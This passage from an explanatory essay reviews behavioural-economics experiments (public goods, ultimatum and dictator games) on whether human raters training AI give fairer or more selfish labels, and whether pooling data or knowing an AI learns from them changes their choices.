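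The study is also about how a moderator should treat comments about social groups, not how to divide money, as in the choice between (8, 2) and (5, 5). Someone who insists on equal treatment in moderation may not mind an unequal division of money. Lerner and colleagues acknowledge that "average American" is vaguer than "other annotators on MTurk", for example, and a rater who wants to offset the pool has to predict how the other raters in it will answer. The annotators earned a flat $2.40, with no reward for accurate predictions.

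Lerner and colleagues then trained models to predict fairness judgements. They used annotators' predictions about the average American, because most of the older data they added contained only those. A model trained this way learns what annotators believe about other people, including their mistaken beliefs.

### Giving less because others give less

So far, we have assumed that a rater's ideal doesn't depend on what she expects of others. But some people want to be fair only if others are too. If a rater's ideal for the model works the same way, she could give a less fair label when she believes others are selfish.

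*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured this with a public goods game. Each of four players has 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 to every player, so the group gets 1.6 back but the contributor gets only 0.4. A player who cares only about money therefore contributes nothing. In Zurich, 44 students filled in a table of how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The table determined the real contribution of one randomly chosen player in each group, so everyone had a reason to fill it in seriously.

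Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Only four of these 22 matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Only 11.9% of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than the others' average. Another 13 students gave nothing, whatever the others gave. False consensus can't explain these results, because the table told students what the others would give. It might explain similar results in an ordinary game, where a generous person who expects others to be generous may be responding to that expectation or projecting her own generosity onto them.

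Someone who wanted the project to reach a certain size would have given more when others gave less. Six students did something like this when others gave more than 10 tokens. They roughly matched the others up to that point, then gave less and less as the others gave more.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, combined the table with ten rounds of the ordinary game and paid 140 students for accurate guesses about the others' contributions. In almost every round of all six sessions, the students on average expected others to give more than they gave themselves, and these guesses were too optimistic. Counterbalancing towards fairness requires the opposite. Epley and Dunning's students predicted their own generosity, which is easy to overestimate, whereas these students had to pay for theirs.

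Suppose a rater's ideal for a model follows the same pattern and is always 0.05 below the average she expects from the others. If she expects 0.5, she wants 0.45, and if she expects 0.2, she wants 0.15. Her honest label therefore falls when she expects less fairness from the others. If the model takes the mean of five raters' labels, she also has a reason to understate her fairness preference in both cases, because her ideal is below the average she expects. Her best reports are 0.25 and 0. If her ideal equaled that average, she would have no reason to misreport.

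Raters probably respond this way less than players in the game do. A player who contributes loses money, and those who hold back profit from her contribution. A rater whose labels train the model to be fair loses nothing to the other raters, unless the model will later divide money among them. In that case, she may not want to be the only one whose money it shares.

Even when money is at stake, not everyone responds to information about what others do. Every semester, the University of Zurich asks its students whether they want to donate 7 francs to a fund for students in financial difficulty and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. In a field experiment there, Frey and Meier (2004) found that information about others' donations made no difference to students who had never given and had the strongest effect on those who were indifferent about giving.

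Drouvelis and Marx (2022) point out that telling donors what others give can reduce donations if the donors had overestimated what others give. For raters, the effect of such information would depend on their motive. If a conditional cooperator learns that the other raters are fairer than she thought, she will label more fairly. But a rater who had been exaggerating her preference for fairness to offset the selfishness she expected from others will label less fairly after learning the same thing.

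## Do people act more fairly when they know they are training an AI?

People may also choose more fairly because they know an AI will learn from their choice, even if no other raters are involved. This could be why the woman in the earlier example gives away 20% herself but labels in favor of giving 35% when she alone trains a model.

The most direct evidence comes from three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU): Lauren Treiman, a doctoral student, and her advisers Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist, and Wouter Kool, a psychologist. In studies since 2023, they have had people play the ultimatum game as responders, who accept or reject an offered share of some money. They tell some players that their choices will train an AI.

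### Training an AI to make offers

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports two online experiments. In the first, 213 people played 24 rounds each. In every round, a partner offered the participant $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from people recruited in a separate experiment. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair.

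The researchers randomly assigned 103 participants to a control condition that never mentioned training. They told the other 110 that their responses would train an AI that they would face in a follow-up session within the next few weeks. In every round, a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded this second group about the training. The researchers didn't say how the AI would learn.

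Rejecting an offer cost participants real money, but very little. At the end, the researchers drew one round at random and paid the participant 5% of what she had earned in it, so a $2 offer was worth 10 cents if its round was drawn. If each amount appeared equally often, a participant who rejected every unfair offer gave up an average of 5 cents.

Even a selfish participant might have thought it worthwhile to reject low offers, because her bonus in the follow-up session would be 15% of her earnings. Suppose the AI learns to make the lowest offer she will accept. If she accepts $3 now, it will offer her $3 later. If she rejects everything below $5, it will offer her $5, and the extra $2 will add 30 cents to her bonus if the researchers pay out that round.

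Participants who were training the AI accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group and about as many fair ones. The paper plots the acceptance rates without printing the percentages, but its test statistics imply that the difference for unfair offers was about 0.36 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people in the same condition typically differ from one another.)

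The second experiment tested whether self-interest was the reason. It had a control group of 101 people and a group of 127 in the same training condition as before. Another 107 people were told that other participants would encounter the AI they were training, but that they never would themselves. The table shows how much less often each training group accepted offers than its control group, again calculated from the test statistics and group sizes.

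| Training group | Who would face the AI | Unfair offers | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | The participant | 0.36 SD lower | No significant difference |
| Second experiment, for self | The participant | 0.62 SD lower | 0.47 SD lower |
| Second experiment, for others | Other participants | 0.69 SD lower | 0.29 SD lower |

People who trained the AI for others rejected unfair offers about as often as people who trained it for themselves, though the data would also fit a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Those training for others clearly differed from the control group, even though they could not expect better offers from the AI they had trained.

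Treiman and colleagues point out that participants may have trained a fair AI for others because they assumed others would do the same for them. A later version of the experiment makes this less likely. According to an account by TRIADS, the WashU institute that funded the work, the researchers told some participants that nobody in the study would encounter the AI, and the results were very similar. In the same account, Kool says he didn't find the original result very surprising, since many studies show people accepting a small loss now for a larger benefit later, but that doesn't explain why people would train a fair AI that no one will encounter.

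In the second experiment, the drop in acceptance of fair offers came mainly from offers of $4, and offers of $5 and $6 showed no such drop. A person who rejects $4 gives up a lot to keep her partner from getting $2 more than she does.

Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference in either experiment. Most earlier studies found that people accept unfair offers from computers more often than from other people. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their participants may have felt less about their human partners because they saw only an anonymous silhouette and took part online.

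### After the training has ended

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. As before, offers came from people or an AI, and participants who were training an AI were teaching it to make proposals. They changed their behaviour to make the AI fairer whether or not they could benefit directly. A newspaper report, reprinted by GovTech as *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, includes both of the 2023 designs among these experiments. The two papers may therefore share some data, so it would be unsafe to count their experiments as seven independent tests.

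In one experiment, the researchers removed the picture of a webcam because it might have made participants feel watched and behave better. Participants in the training group still gave up money to make the AI fairer, so the picture is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But participants may feel observed whenever they know that an AI is learning from their choices, even without the picture.

The researchers also invited participants back to play again and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. According to GovTech, the sessions were two or three days apart. People who had trained an AI in the first session kept playing the same way.

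Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. I'm less sure, because the first session took only about five minutes. A participant who had settled on a rule such as "nothing under $4" could simply have remembered it or wanted to be consistent. Whatever the reason, she couldn't have been trying to influence the AI in the second session, since she knew it would learn nothing from her.

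Because the change in behaviour persists, it is also harder to measure how someone ordinarily chooses after she has trained an AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant normally rejects 40% of unfair offers but rejects 60% while training. If an experimenter measures her ordinary behaviour first, he will see the 20-point difference. If she trains the AI first, she may reject 60% both times, and he will wrongly conclude that training made no difference.

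### Training an AI to answer offers

When the AI is learning to make offers, someone who will meet it later has reasons of both fairness and self-interest to reject an offer of $2. Rejecting it punishes an unfair offer and may lead to a better one next time. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) separated the two motives by changing the AI's role.

In three experiments, participants again decided whether to accept money, but those in the training conditions were also teaching an AI to respond to proposals. In a follow-up session, either they or other participants would make proposals to that AI. A participant who will make the proposals herself and wants to earn as much as possible should accept a low offer. Accepting $2 earns her $2 now and teaches the AI to accept $2, which lets her keep $8 when she proposes. If she rejects it, she earns nothing now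 and may have to offer the AI $5 later.

Participants rejected unfair offers even though those who would face the AI were likely to lose money in both sessions by doing so. This is the best evidence in the series that participants weren't just trying to increase their own later earnings.

Treiman and colleagues take the result to mean that people rely more on intuition when they train an AI. On this account, participants immediately want to reject an unfair offer and don't stop to work out what would pay best. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* provides some independent support for linking rejection to intuition. The finding in its title suggests that people who are more inclined to question their first response are also more willing to take the money.

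But the researchers contrast intuitive behaviour driven by social norms with deliberate behaviour aimed at personal gain, which leaves out people who deliberately choose fairness. A participant might think carefully and decide that the AI ought to refuse insulting offers, even if she will be the one making them.

A rater has to deliberate to offset other people's labels, so people are less likely to do this if they mostly follow their first reaction when they train an AI.

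How quickly people reject an offer also depends on how unfair it is. Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014), in *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, made responders wait 1, 2, 8 or 15 seconds before answering. People tended to accept a 60:40 split after a short delay and reject it after a longer one, but they tended to reject a 90:10 split after a short delay. In the second of the 2023 experiments, training made people more likely to reject $4 out of $10, a 60:40 split. These rejections could therefore mean that participants in the training groups thought about the offers for longer.

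The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives or strategies. In WashU's account, Kool suggests that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. He says participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

### Does it matter whether people read about the training?

*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) complicates the idea that people act on a first reaction. The paper, which Kool's research group, CDM Lab, lists as submitted, examines the kind of consent process that privacy rules increasingly require. In the first of two experiments, the researchers varied whether participants could opt into AI training and whether they could choose to read how their data would train an AI for future participants.

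Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who didn't know about any training, while those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. In the second experiment, reading times and changes in behaviour were about the same whether the description was detailed or brief.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that telling people about AI training changes their behaviour only if they engage with the information. This would make sense if people who read the information had a clearer idea of whom the AI would affect and adjusted their choices accordingly. If Treiman and colleagues are right, just knowing that an AI is learning, or vaguely feeling watched, isn't enough. An immediate dislike of unfair offers wouldn't explain the difference either, since people who skip the information can dislike a $2 offer just as much.

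However, participants decided for themselves whether to read. More conscientious people may be more likely both to read about the training and to reject unfair offers, so readers might have rejected more offers even without reading. Comparing everyone who had the option to read with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, because the researchers controlled who got the option, but it would also dilute the effect. As a made-up example, if reading raised a person's rejection rate for unfair offers by 20 percentage points and a quarter of people read, the rate across the whole group would rise by only 5 points.

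The training effect could be smaller among commercial raters than in the 2023 experiments, where participants saw a reminder in every round. Raters generally know that they are producing data for an AI, but many may know little about what it will do or for whom, and may not look for more information.

### From rejected offers to fairness labels

An ultimatum game measures the responder's α, her aversion to being behind. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, accepting an offer of s dollars out of 10, where s is below 5, gives her a utility of

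U = s − α(10 − 2s)

while rejecting it gives her 0. She therefore rejects $1 if her α is above 0.125, $2 if it is above about 0.33, $3 if it is above 0.75 and $4 if it is above 2. Someone with the average α of 0.434 would reject the two lowest offers and accept $3. If she also rejects $3 when she is training an AI, she is acting like a person with a much higher α.

Her β, or aversion to being ahead, doesn't matter here. But if a rater sees herself as the user who would receive 8 in the choice between (8, 2) and (5, 5), her β determines whether she prefers the equal split. Treiman and colleagues' participants taught the AI to be fairer to people in the responder's role, which was also their own. They might have been less keen to teach it fairness at the expense of someone with the larger share. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not apply to the dictator game, which Klockmann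 and colleagues used in the training experiments covered in the next section.

People don't always use their influence over an AI to make it fairer. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations with users. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic messages.

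A participant who rejects $2 only while she is training an AI may sincerely want it to offer more, so she isn't necessarily misreporting her preference. Her rejection could still mislead developers who need to know how people ordinarily behave. Treiman's example in GovTech is people who drive especially carefully because they are training a self-driving car. In a city like St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that learned only from careful driving might be more dangerous.

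These studies compare people who are training an AI with people who aren't, so they can't show whether pooling makes a difference. The 2023 paper's description of the instructions doesn't mention combining participants' data, but some participants may have assumed that the AI would learn from many people. A participant who expected the others to accept $2 would then have had a reason to reject more offers than if she were training it alone. The researchers didn't ask about such beliefs, so counterbalancing could account for some of the effect or none of it.

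The results suggest that people's ordinary choices and their pooled labels might differ by about 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations for unfair offers (see the table), even if no rater thought about what the others would do.

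## Does pooling many people's data make their choices fairer or more selfish?

Pooling could widen or narrow that difference. To find out which, an experimenter would compare private with pooled labels and ask the raters how selfish they expect the others to be. A search of research papers and the web in October 2026 found no such experiment.

Theorists have discussed the incentive to misreport, though. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. It cites Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that fitting a reward model can amount to a Borda count when raters differ in ways the model doesn't see. A Borda count gives an option points for every rival it beats on each ballot. Under that rule, a rater can sometimes get a model she likes better by misreporting. But according to *Strategyproof Reinforcement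 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), existing methods for combining labels from raters with different preferences assume that everyone labels truthfully.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment on teaching preferences to an AI. People conveyed their preferences better by making choices than by writing prompts, and as few as two choices predicted as well as a prompt. However, those preferences were about risk, and each person was teaching the AI about herself.

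*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) comes closest to testing the effect of pooling. The researchers used people's choices in dictator games to train an algorithm, and varied how much of the training data came from each person. People chose more selfishly when more of the data came from other people. If they had been trying to offset selfish raters, they would have chosen less selfishly.

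### Thirty choices and a thirty-first

Students from the subject pool of Goethe University Frankfurt's economics laboratory took part online in summer 2020. Each first earned 1,200 points by finding sequences of digits in blocks of zeros and ones, a task tedious enough to make people feel entitled to the money. The researchers then paired the students and made one member of each pair the dictator for the rest of the experiment.

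The dictator made 30 choices between two divisions of points, X and Y. X always gave her at least as much as Y, so the researchers call it the selfish option. In many of the choices the receiver did better under Y, while in others X was better for both. The choices also varied in the total points, in who was ahead, and in how much the dictator had to give up to raise the receiver's payoff. This variation let the researchers estimate α and β. At the end, they drew one of the 30 choices at random and paid both people one euro per 100 points from that choice.

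For a 31st pair of options, a random forest made the choice instead of the dictator. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the receiver gets more than a certain amount. The program built ten trees from the recorded choices, each using a random part of the data, and picked the option with the most votes among the trees. The trees could use eight facts about each game: the four payoffs, and the sum and difference of the payoffs in each option. As a check, Klockmann and colleagues trained forests on 24 of each dictator's choices and had them predict the other six, which they did correctly 84% of the time.

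The forest's choice paid both members of the pair as much as one of the dictator's own choices would have. The dictator therefore had a reason to care what the forest learned, and the instructions explained this before she started.

The treatments differed in whose choices trained the forest. The paper names them after pivotality, meaning how much one person's choices can change the result. The table gives plainer names first.

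| Treatment | Name in the paper | Dictators | Training data | Whom the forest's choice paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole control | Full Pivotality | 34 | Her 30 choices | Her own pair |
| Sole control, for others | Full Pivotality-Others | 30 | Her 30 choices | Another pair |
| Pool of two | Shared Pivotality | 34 | Half hers, half an earlier dictator's | Her own pair, and the earlier pair at half the rate |
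| Pool of 100 | No Pivotality | 29 | 1% hers, 99% from 99 earlier dictators | Her own pair |

Each choice could pay out directly and also served as a training label for the forest, so a dictator could not give the forest a fairer example without risking her own money.

### More selfish choices in both pools

Klockmann and colleagues look at all 30 games and then at just those with a real conflict, where X paid the dictator more and Y paid the receiver more.

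| Treatment | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, conflict games | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole control | 70.3% | 66.0% | 0.082 | 0.394 |
| Sole control, for others | 70.9% | 68.5% | 0.054 | 0.382 |
| Pool of two | 77.3% | 80.1% | −0.047 | 0.246 |
| Pool of 100 | 79.2% | 80.3% | −0.050 | 0.253 |

In conflict games, dictators in the pool of 100 took the selfish option 14 percentage points more often than those with sole control (p = 0.019). The increase was nearly the same in the pool of two (p = 0.010). Each group had about 30 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For the pool of 100, the standard errors imply a plausible range of about 3 to 26 points.

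The β in this table is the same as Fehr and Schmidt's. A dictator who is ahead will give up at most β/(1 − β) euros to give the receiver one more. That is about 65 cents for a typical dictator with sole control and about 34 cents for one in the pool of 100. In a choice between (8, 2) and (7, 4), the dictator gives up half a unit for each unit the receiver gains, so the one with sole control would choose (7, 4) and the one in the pool would choose (8, 2). Both would still choose (8, 2) over (5, 5), because choosing (5, 5) would require a β above 0.5.

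Here α has the opposite sign from Fehr and Schmidt's, as in Fehr and Charness's review, so a negative value means that the dictator minds being behind. With sole control, α was slightly positive, which is unusual, though it could also be zero (p = 0.084). Klockmann and colleagues suggest that dictators with full control may care more about the total payoff. In games where Y had the larger total, those dictators did choose X less often than dictators in either pool. Part of the preference that pooling weakened may therefore have been for larger totals rather than equality, but the totals are equal when a rater chooses between (8, 2) and (5, 5).

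The result depends somewhat on the analysis. When the researchers adjusted for gender, age, semester and whether a student was studying economics, the differences between sole control and the two pools were significant only at the 10% level. But they had registered their sample size and hypotheses in advance, including the prediction that both pools would be more selfish, so they were not searching the data for a difference to report.

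All four groups knew that they were training an AI, so the experiment can't show how any of them would have chosen without knowing that. If sole control makes people fairer than usual, as the ultimatum-game experiments by Treiman and colleagues suggest, pooling may only have returned the Frankfurt dictators to their usual behaviour.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) published the study in the *European Economic Review* three years later under a new title, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*. They reach the same conclusion and add that the resulting algorithms favoured selfish decisions.

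### Is weaker responsibility the reason?

Klockmann and colleagues think pooling gives people an excuse. Someone who supplies 1% of the data can tell herself that the algorithm will do whatever the other 99 people have taught it, and then take the money with less guilt. This is similar to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others who could help are present.

Before running the experiment, the researchers considered another explanation. A dictator with sole control influences her own payoff in the 31st game, while one in a large pool hardly does, so dictators in the pool might take more money in the first 30 games to compensate. To distinguish this explanation from one based on responsibility, the researchers included a treatment in which dictators had sole control over another pair's outcome. These dictators were fully responsible for the forest's decision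 but had nothing to gain from it. They should have behaved like the pool of 100 if money mattered, and like dictators with sole control over their own outcome if responsibility did.

They took the selfish option in 68.5% of conflict games, close to the 66.0% in the other sole-control treatment and about 12 points below the pool of 100. That 12-point gap is roughly twice its standard error, so the data favour responsibility as the explanation. They don't rule out an effect of money, because with groups this small, the true difference between the two sole-control treatments could be up to about 15 points.

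The results from the pool of two also fit the responsibility account better than the monetary one. Dictators in that pool kept half of their influence over the 31st game, so if they were making up for lost influence, they should have been more selfish than dictators with sole control but less selfish than those in the pool of 100. Instead they were about as selfish as those in the pool of 100. The responsibility account can explain this, because one other person may be enough to share the blame with.

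Still, the evidence for responsibility comes only from ruling out other explanations. The paper reports how satisfied participants were with the forest's choice and how well they thought it matched their preferences, but not how responsible they felt. Reading about other dictators may itself have had some effect, for example by making participants think about what people normally do. The treatment for others doesn't completely rule this out, because participants there read about only one other dictator who would affect their payoff.

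Research outside AI makes it more believable that people use this excuse. Klockmann and colleagues cite *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020). By their account, this experiment showed that people who can tell themselves their actions don't influence an outcome tend to use this story to act more selfishly while still thinking well of themselves. They also cite Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2015), who found that people vote strategically to avoid casting the decisive vote for an unpopular result. Such a vote is a kind of misreport, but the voter is trying to escape blame and may not care about changing the outcome.

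The excuse could be irrelevant to raters. The dictator in a pool wanted an excuse because X earned her money. A rater who labels (8, 2) as the better output doesn't receive the 8, so she has little to excuse. Responsibility might still affect how carefully she thinks about the strangers her label affects. But an effect that depends on temptation would shrink without it, and some theories even predict that people vote more morally when their votes are unlikely to decide the outcome.

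### Did the dictators have a reason to counterbalance?

Dictators in the pools chose Y less often, though they should have chosen it more often if they had wanted to offset other people's selfishness. This counts against counterbalancing only if someone in their position would have gained from offsetting others' selfishness.

A dictator who wanted the larger payoff in the 31st game had no reason to train the forest to be fair, because a selfish choice by the forest would give her that payoff. Only a dictator who was willing to give up money in that game, and who feared that the pooled data would lead the forest to choose selfishly for her, could have wanted to push it towards fairness.

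Suppose such a dictator has a β of 0.4. She prefers (8, 2) to (5, 5) (utility 5.6 versus 5), but she prefers (7, 5) to (8, 2) (utility 6.2 versus 5.6). She worries that the 31st game will offer the second pair and that the forest, trained on selfish people's choices, will pick (8, 2). To add a generous choice to its training data, she could choose (5, 5) when offered the first pair, even though she prefers (8, 2).

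This costs her 0.6 if the researchers draw that game for payment, which happens one time in 30, so the expected cost is 0.02. She gains 0.6 if the forest then picks (7, 5) instead of (8, 2), so exaggerating is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of that pick by more than one in 30, or about 3.3 percentage points. In the pool of 100, her choice is one of 3,000. If its influence is proportional, it raises the chance by about 0.03 points, a hundredth of what she needs.

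In the pool of two, her choice is one of 60 and raises the chance by about 1.7 points, half of what she needs. The forest's choice also pays the earlier pair at half the rate. Even if she cared about that pair as much as her own, the gain would be only 50% larger, and exaggerating would still cost more than it was worth. The options in this example are invented, and a real forest gives more weight to games that resemble the one it has to decide, so a dictator with strong views about one kind of game might have found an exaggeration worthwhile. But in general, dictators bore the full cost of setting a fair example and gained very little influence over the forest.

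The forest's voting method further weakened the incentive to exaggerate. All dictators faced the same 30 games, so a forest trained on 100 of them will mostly copy what the majority did in similar games. As with a majority vote between two outputs, an individual can't pull the result further towards Y by exaggerating. Her exaggeration could matter only if her choices in some games affected the forest's predictions about others. Participants may not have seen it this way, because they read in the instructions that the algorithm gave each dictator a weight of 1%. That sounds more like an average, which does give people a reason to exaggerate.

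A dictator could counterbalance even with no influence over the forest, because she kept the same receiver throughout. If she expected the pooled data to leave him with too little in the 31st game, she could make it up to him by choosing Y more often in the first 30. Dictators in the pool of 100 had more reason to do this than dictators with sole control, who could train the forest to be as generous as they liked. The higher share of selfish choices suggests that few people compensated their receivers in this way, or that the excuse had a stronger effect.

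The experiment is therefore good evidence that pooling can make people's costly choices more selfish, but only weak evidence about raters who lose nothing by exaggerating their preference for fairness.

### People who expected selfishness were more selfish

Dictators in every treatment except sole control also guessed what a forest trained on the other dictators would choose in several pairs of options. They guessed after making their own choices but before learning what the forest had done, and earned 100 points for each correct guess. Klockmann and colleagues then compared how many selfish choices each dictator expected in three of these pairs with how often she had chosen X herself.

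Dictators who expected more selfish choices also made more of them. Each additional selfish choice a dictator expected went with a rise in her own share of selfish choices of 5.3 percentage points in the pool of 100, 7.6 points in the pool of two, and 13.5 points when she alone controlled another pair's outcome. In this last treatment, a dictator who expected no selfish choices would have chosen selfishly about 49% of the time, and one who expected three about 90% of the time.

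This pattern is not clear evidence against counterbalancing, even though people who expect selfishness and want to offset it should choose more fairly. False consensus could produce the same pattern. Dictators also made their guesses after their choices, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to justify what they had done.

A positive relationship is even compatible with a group in which everybody counterbalances. Take three raters with ideal fairness weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, who expect the others to average 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25. Suppose each of them raises her report by half the gap between her ideal and what she expects:

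| Ideal | Expected average of the others | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.475 |

All three raters overstate their preference for fairness, yet the one who expects the most selfishness gives the least fair report. An experimenter would have to know both each rater's ideal and her belief to detect the exaggeration. The Frankfurt dictators each took part in only one treatment, so the experiment did not separately measure what they would have chosen with sole control.

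Klockmann and colleagues instead infer from the beliefs that people who know their data hardly matter don't need to believe that others are selfish in order to be selfish themselves. They base this on the relationship being statistically significant in the pool of two and when dictators had sole control over another pair, but not in the pool of 100. The evidence for this is weak. The estimate for the pool of 100 is 1.7 times its standard error, just short of significance, and only about 2 points below the estimate for the pool of two. It also differs from the 13.5 points found under sole control by only about 1.7 times the standard error of that difference. The researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

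A regression line passes through the averages of the data, so the same figures imply that dictators in each pool expected, on average, about 1.8 selfish choices out of three. In one of the three pairs, choosing Y would have cost the dictator nothing, so a purely selfish person had a reason to choose X in only two. Many participants thus seem to have expected a rather selfish forest, as counterbalancing requires. Participants in the pools still chose more selfishly than people with sole control did. The average belief didn't differ significantly between treatments, so dictators apparently didn't foresee that pooling would make others more selfish.

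### Training an AI for future participants

An AI company's raters affect many people besides themselves. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval ran a companion experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (2022), to test whether dictators choose more fairly if they know that the AI will also make decisions for people who come later. They used the same kind of games and again had a random forest decide the 31st, but trained it on only one dictator's choices.

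In the first new treatment, the researchers told dictators that their choices would also train an AI for a pair in a future session. In the second, the dictator and receiver would also later get a bonus that depended on how much their counterparts in that future pair earned. Neither change made dictators choose more fairly. In the second treatment, a dictator might earn more by training the AI to be selfish, because her bonus grew with the future dictator's payoff.

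In two further treatments, the dictator could no longer be sure of keeping the dictator's payoff. In one, there was a 50% chance that she and her receiver would swap the payoffs from the forest's decision. The other combined this with the link to a future pair, so the dictator and receiver also had a 50% chance of swapping the bonuses they got from that pair. These treatments changed behaviour a great deal. In the treatment with both features, dictators more often chose the option with the larger total even if it cost them money, and they more often chose the altruistic option when it reduced inequality. They also chose the selfish option less often in games where they got less than the receiver under both options.

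A dictator who cared only about money should have kept choosing X in her own 30 games. She had an even chance of either role in the 31st, so (8, 2) and (5, 5) would earn her the same on average. Klockmann and colleagues found that choices changed more than expected earnings could explain. One possible explanation is aversion to inequality, since people who dislike inequality would prefer the equal split when they don't know their role. The researchers suggest another, that uncertainty about the future helps people look beyond their immediate interests.

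These results bear on whether concern for everyone affected could motivate a rater even in a very large pool. When dictators had complete influence over one additional pair, knowing about it made no noticeable difference to their choices. One pair of students is far fewer people than the users of a commercial model, and helping them meant giving up money, but the result gives some reason to doubt that people automatically add up the consequences for strangers.

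Both experiments use the same baseline, the 34 dictators who had sole control over their own pair's outcome. If those dictators happened to be unusually generous, the comparisons in both papers would be affected, and the pools in the first experiment would look too selfish. But dictators training an AI for another pair, for a future pair, or for a future pair that would earn them a bonus did not differ significantly from the baseline, which makes it less likely that the 34 were unusual.

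A commercial rater's position is somewhere between the two experiments. The dictators in the pool of 100 had very little influence, but they knew they would gain from any selfish decision the forest made. A rater who helps train a chatbot may have even less influence, and she usually can't tell whether it will divide money in her favour or someone else's.

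## What else could make labels look fairer than private choices?

A rater who can't tell whether the finished model will divide money in her favour gives up nothing when she labels for an equal split. That alone could make her labels fairer than her private choices, even if she never thinks about the other raters. She might also enjoy taking the fair side, sincerely want a rule she doesn't follow herself, or have no settled preference. An experimenter could mistake any of these for counterbalancing.

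### When fairness is free

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, someone with the average β chooses (8, 2) over (5, 5) when she divides her own money. If the money belongs to two strangers, equality costs her nothing, so even a slight dislike of inequality is enough to make her label for (5, 5). Her label would then look fairer than her private choice even though both were honest.

Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, measured how much people's generosity depends on what it costs them. They asked 1,195 UK residents to divide £1 with an anonymous stranger. They paid everyone in one group, paid one person in ten in a second group, and told a third group that the money was hypothetical. They later repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new participants. The table shows the average share people gave away.

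| Amount | Real money | One-in-ten chance of real money | Hypothetical money |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | About 42% | About 42% | About 42% |
| £5 | 31.4% | 42.4% | 41.1% |

With £5, people gave almost 10 percentage points less when the money was real. The researchers think £1 was too little for participants to treat it differently from imaginary money. A one-in-ten chance of £5, worth 50p on average, made no visible difference either. The two experiments took place four years apart, and the £5 participants were about 13 years older on average, so the amount of money may not fully explain the different results. But the researchers assigned people to the three £5 groups at random, so the 10-point gap is good evidence that people give less when giving costs them real money.

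At £1, there was a smaller difference that the averages don't show. When the money was hypothetical, the share of people who chose a split at or near half was 6 to 10 percentage points higher, depending on the comparison, and slightly fewer people gave everything away. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts this, because someone who dislikes inequality in both directions has no reason to give more or less than half when giving costs them nothing.

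Many participants may not have understood that "hypothetical" meant nobody would be paid. Brañas-Garza and his colleagues asked another 299 people how likely it was that anyone would receive real money. Fewer than 30% of those who had read that payments were "hypothetical" were sure that nobody would, compared with 70% of those told that the money was not real. That second group also gave more, £2.03 out of £5 compared with £1.64. If people partly believe that hypothetical money is real, experiments will understate how much fairer they are when fairness costs them nothing. However, people who read "hypothetical" in the earlier £5 experiment had given £2.05, so the £1.64 could be partly due to chance. Asking about real payments just before the decision may also have made people think about money.

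Raters usually judge outcomes for other people rather than divide imaginary money of their own. In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) studied a closer case with 1,602 American adults. Each respondent saw pairs of workers, described by gender, age, education, parents' education, working hours and earnings, and moved a slider to redistribute the two workers' combined earnings. The researchers told about half of the respondents that one of the workers was real, and that one respondent's decision would set that worker's pay for a month. They had in fact hired someone, who could earn between $500 and $5,700.

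Having a real worker made almost no difference to respondents' answers. On the five questions that everyone answered, the average share given to the first worker differed between the groups by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The average gap between the two workers' earnings was wider with a real worker on three questions and narrower on two.

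This doesn't contradict the £5 result, because Hufe and Weishaar's respondents had no money of their own at stake in either group. Their answers suggest that people don't exaggerate how fair they want an outcome to be just because nobody will experience it. But the evidence is weaker than a month's pay makes it sound. The real-worker group had about 800 people and only one decision counted, so moving $1,000 from one worker to the other changed the real worker's expected pay by no more than about $1.25.

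People don't always choose equality when they give up nothing for it. Most of the same respondents took an intermediate position, accepting some inequality based on factors such as education and working hours. A rater might therefore label (8, 2) as the better output if the prompt said that one person had done most of the work. Her labels would then look less fair than her gifts to anonymous strangers.

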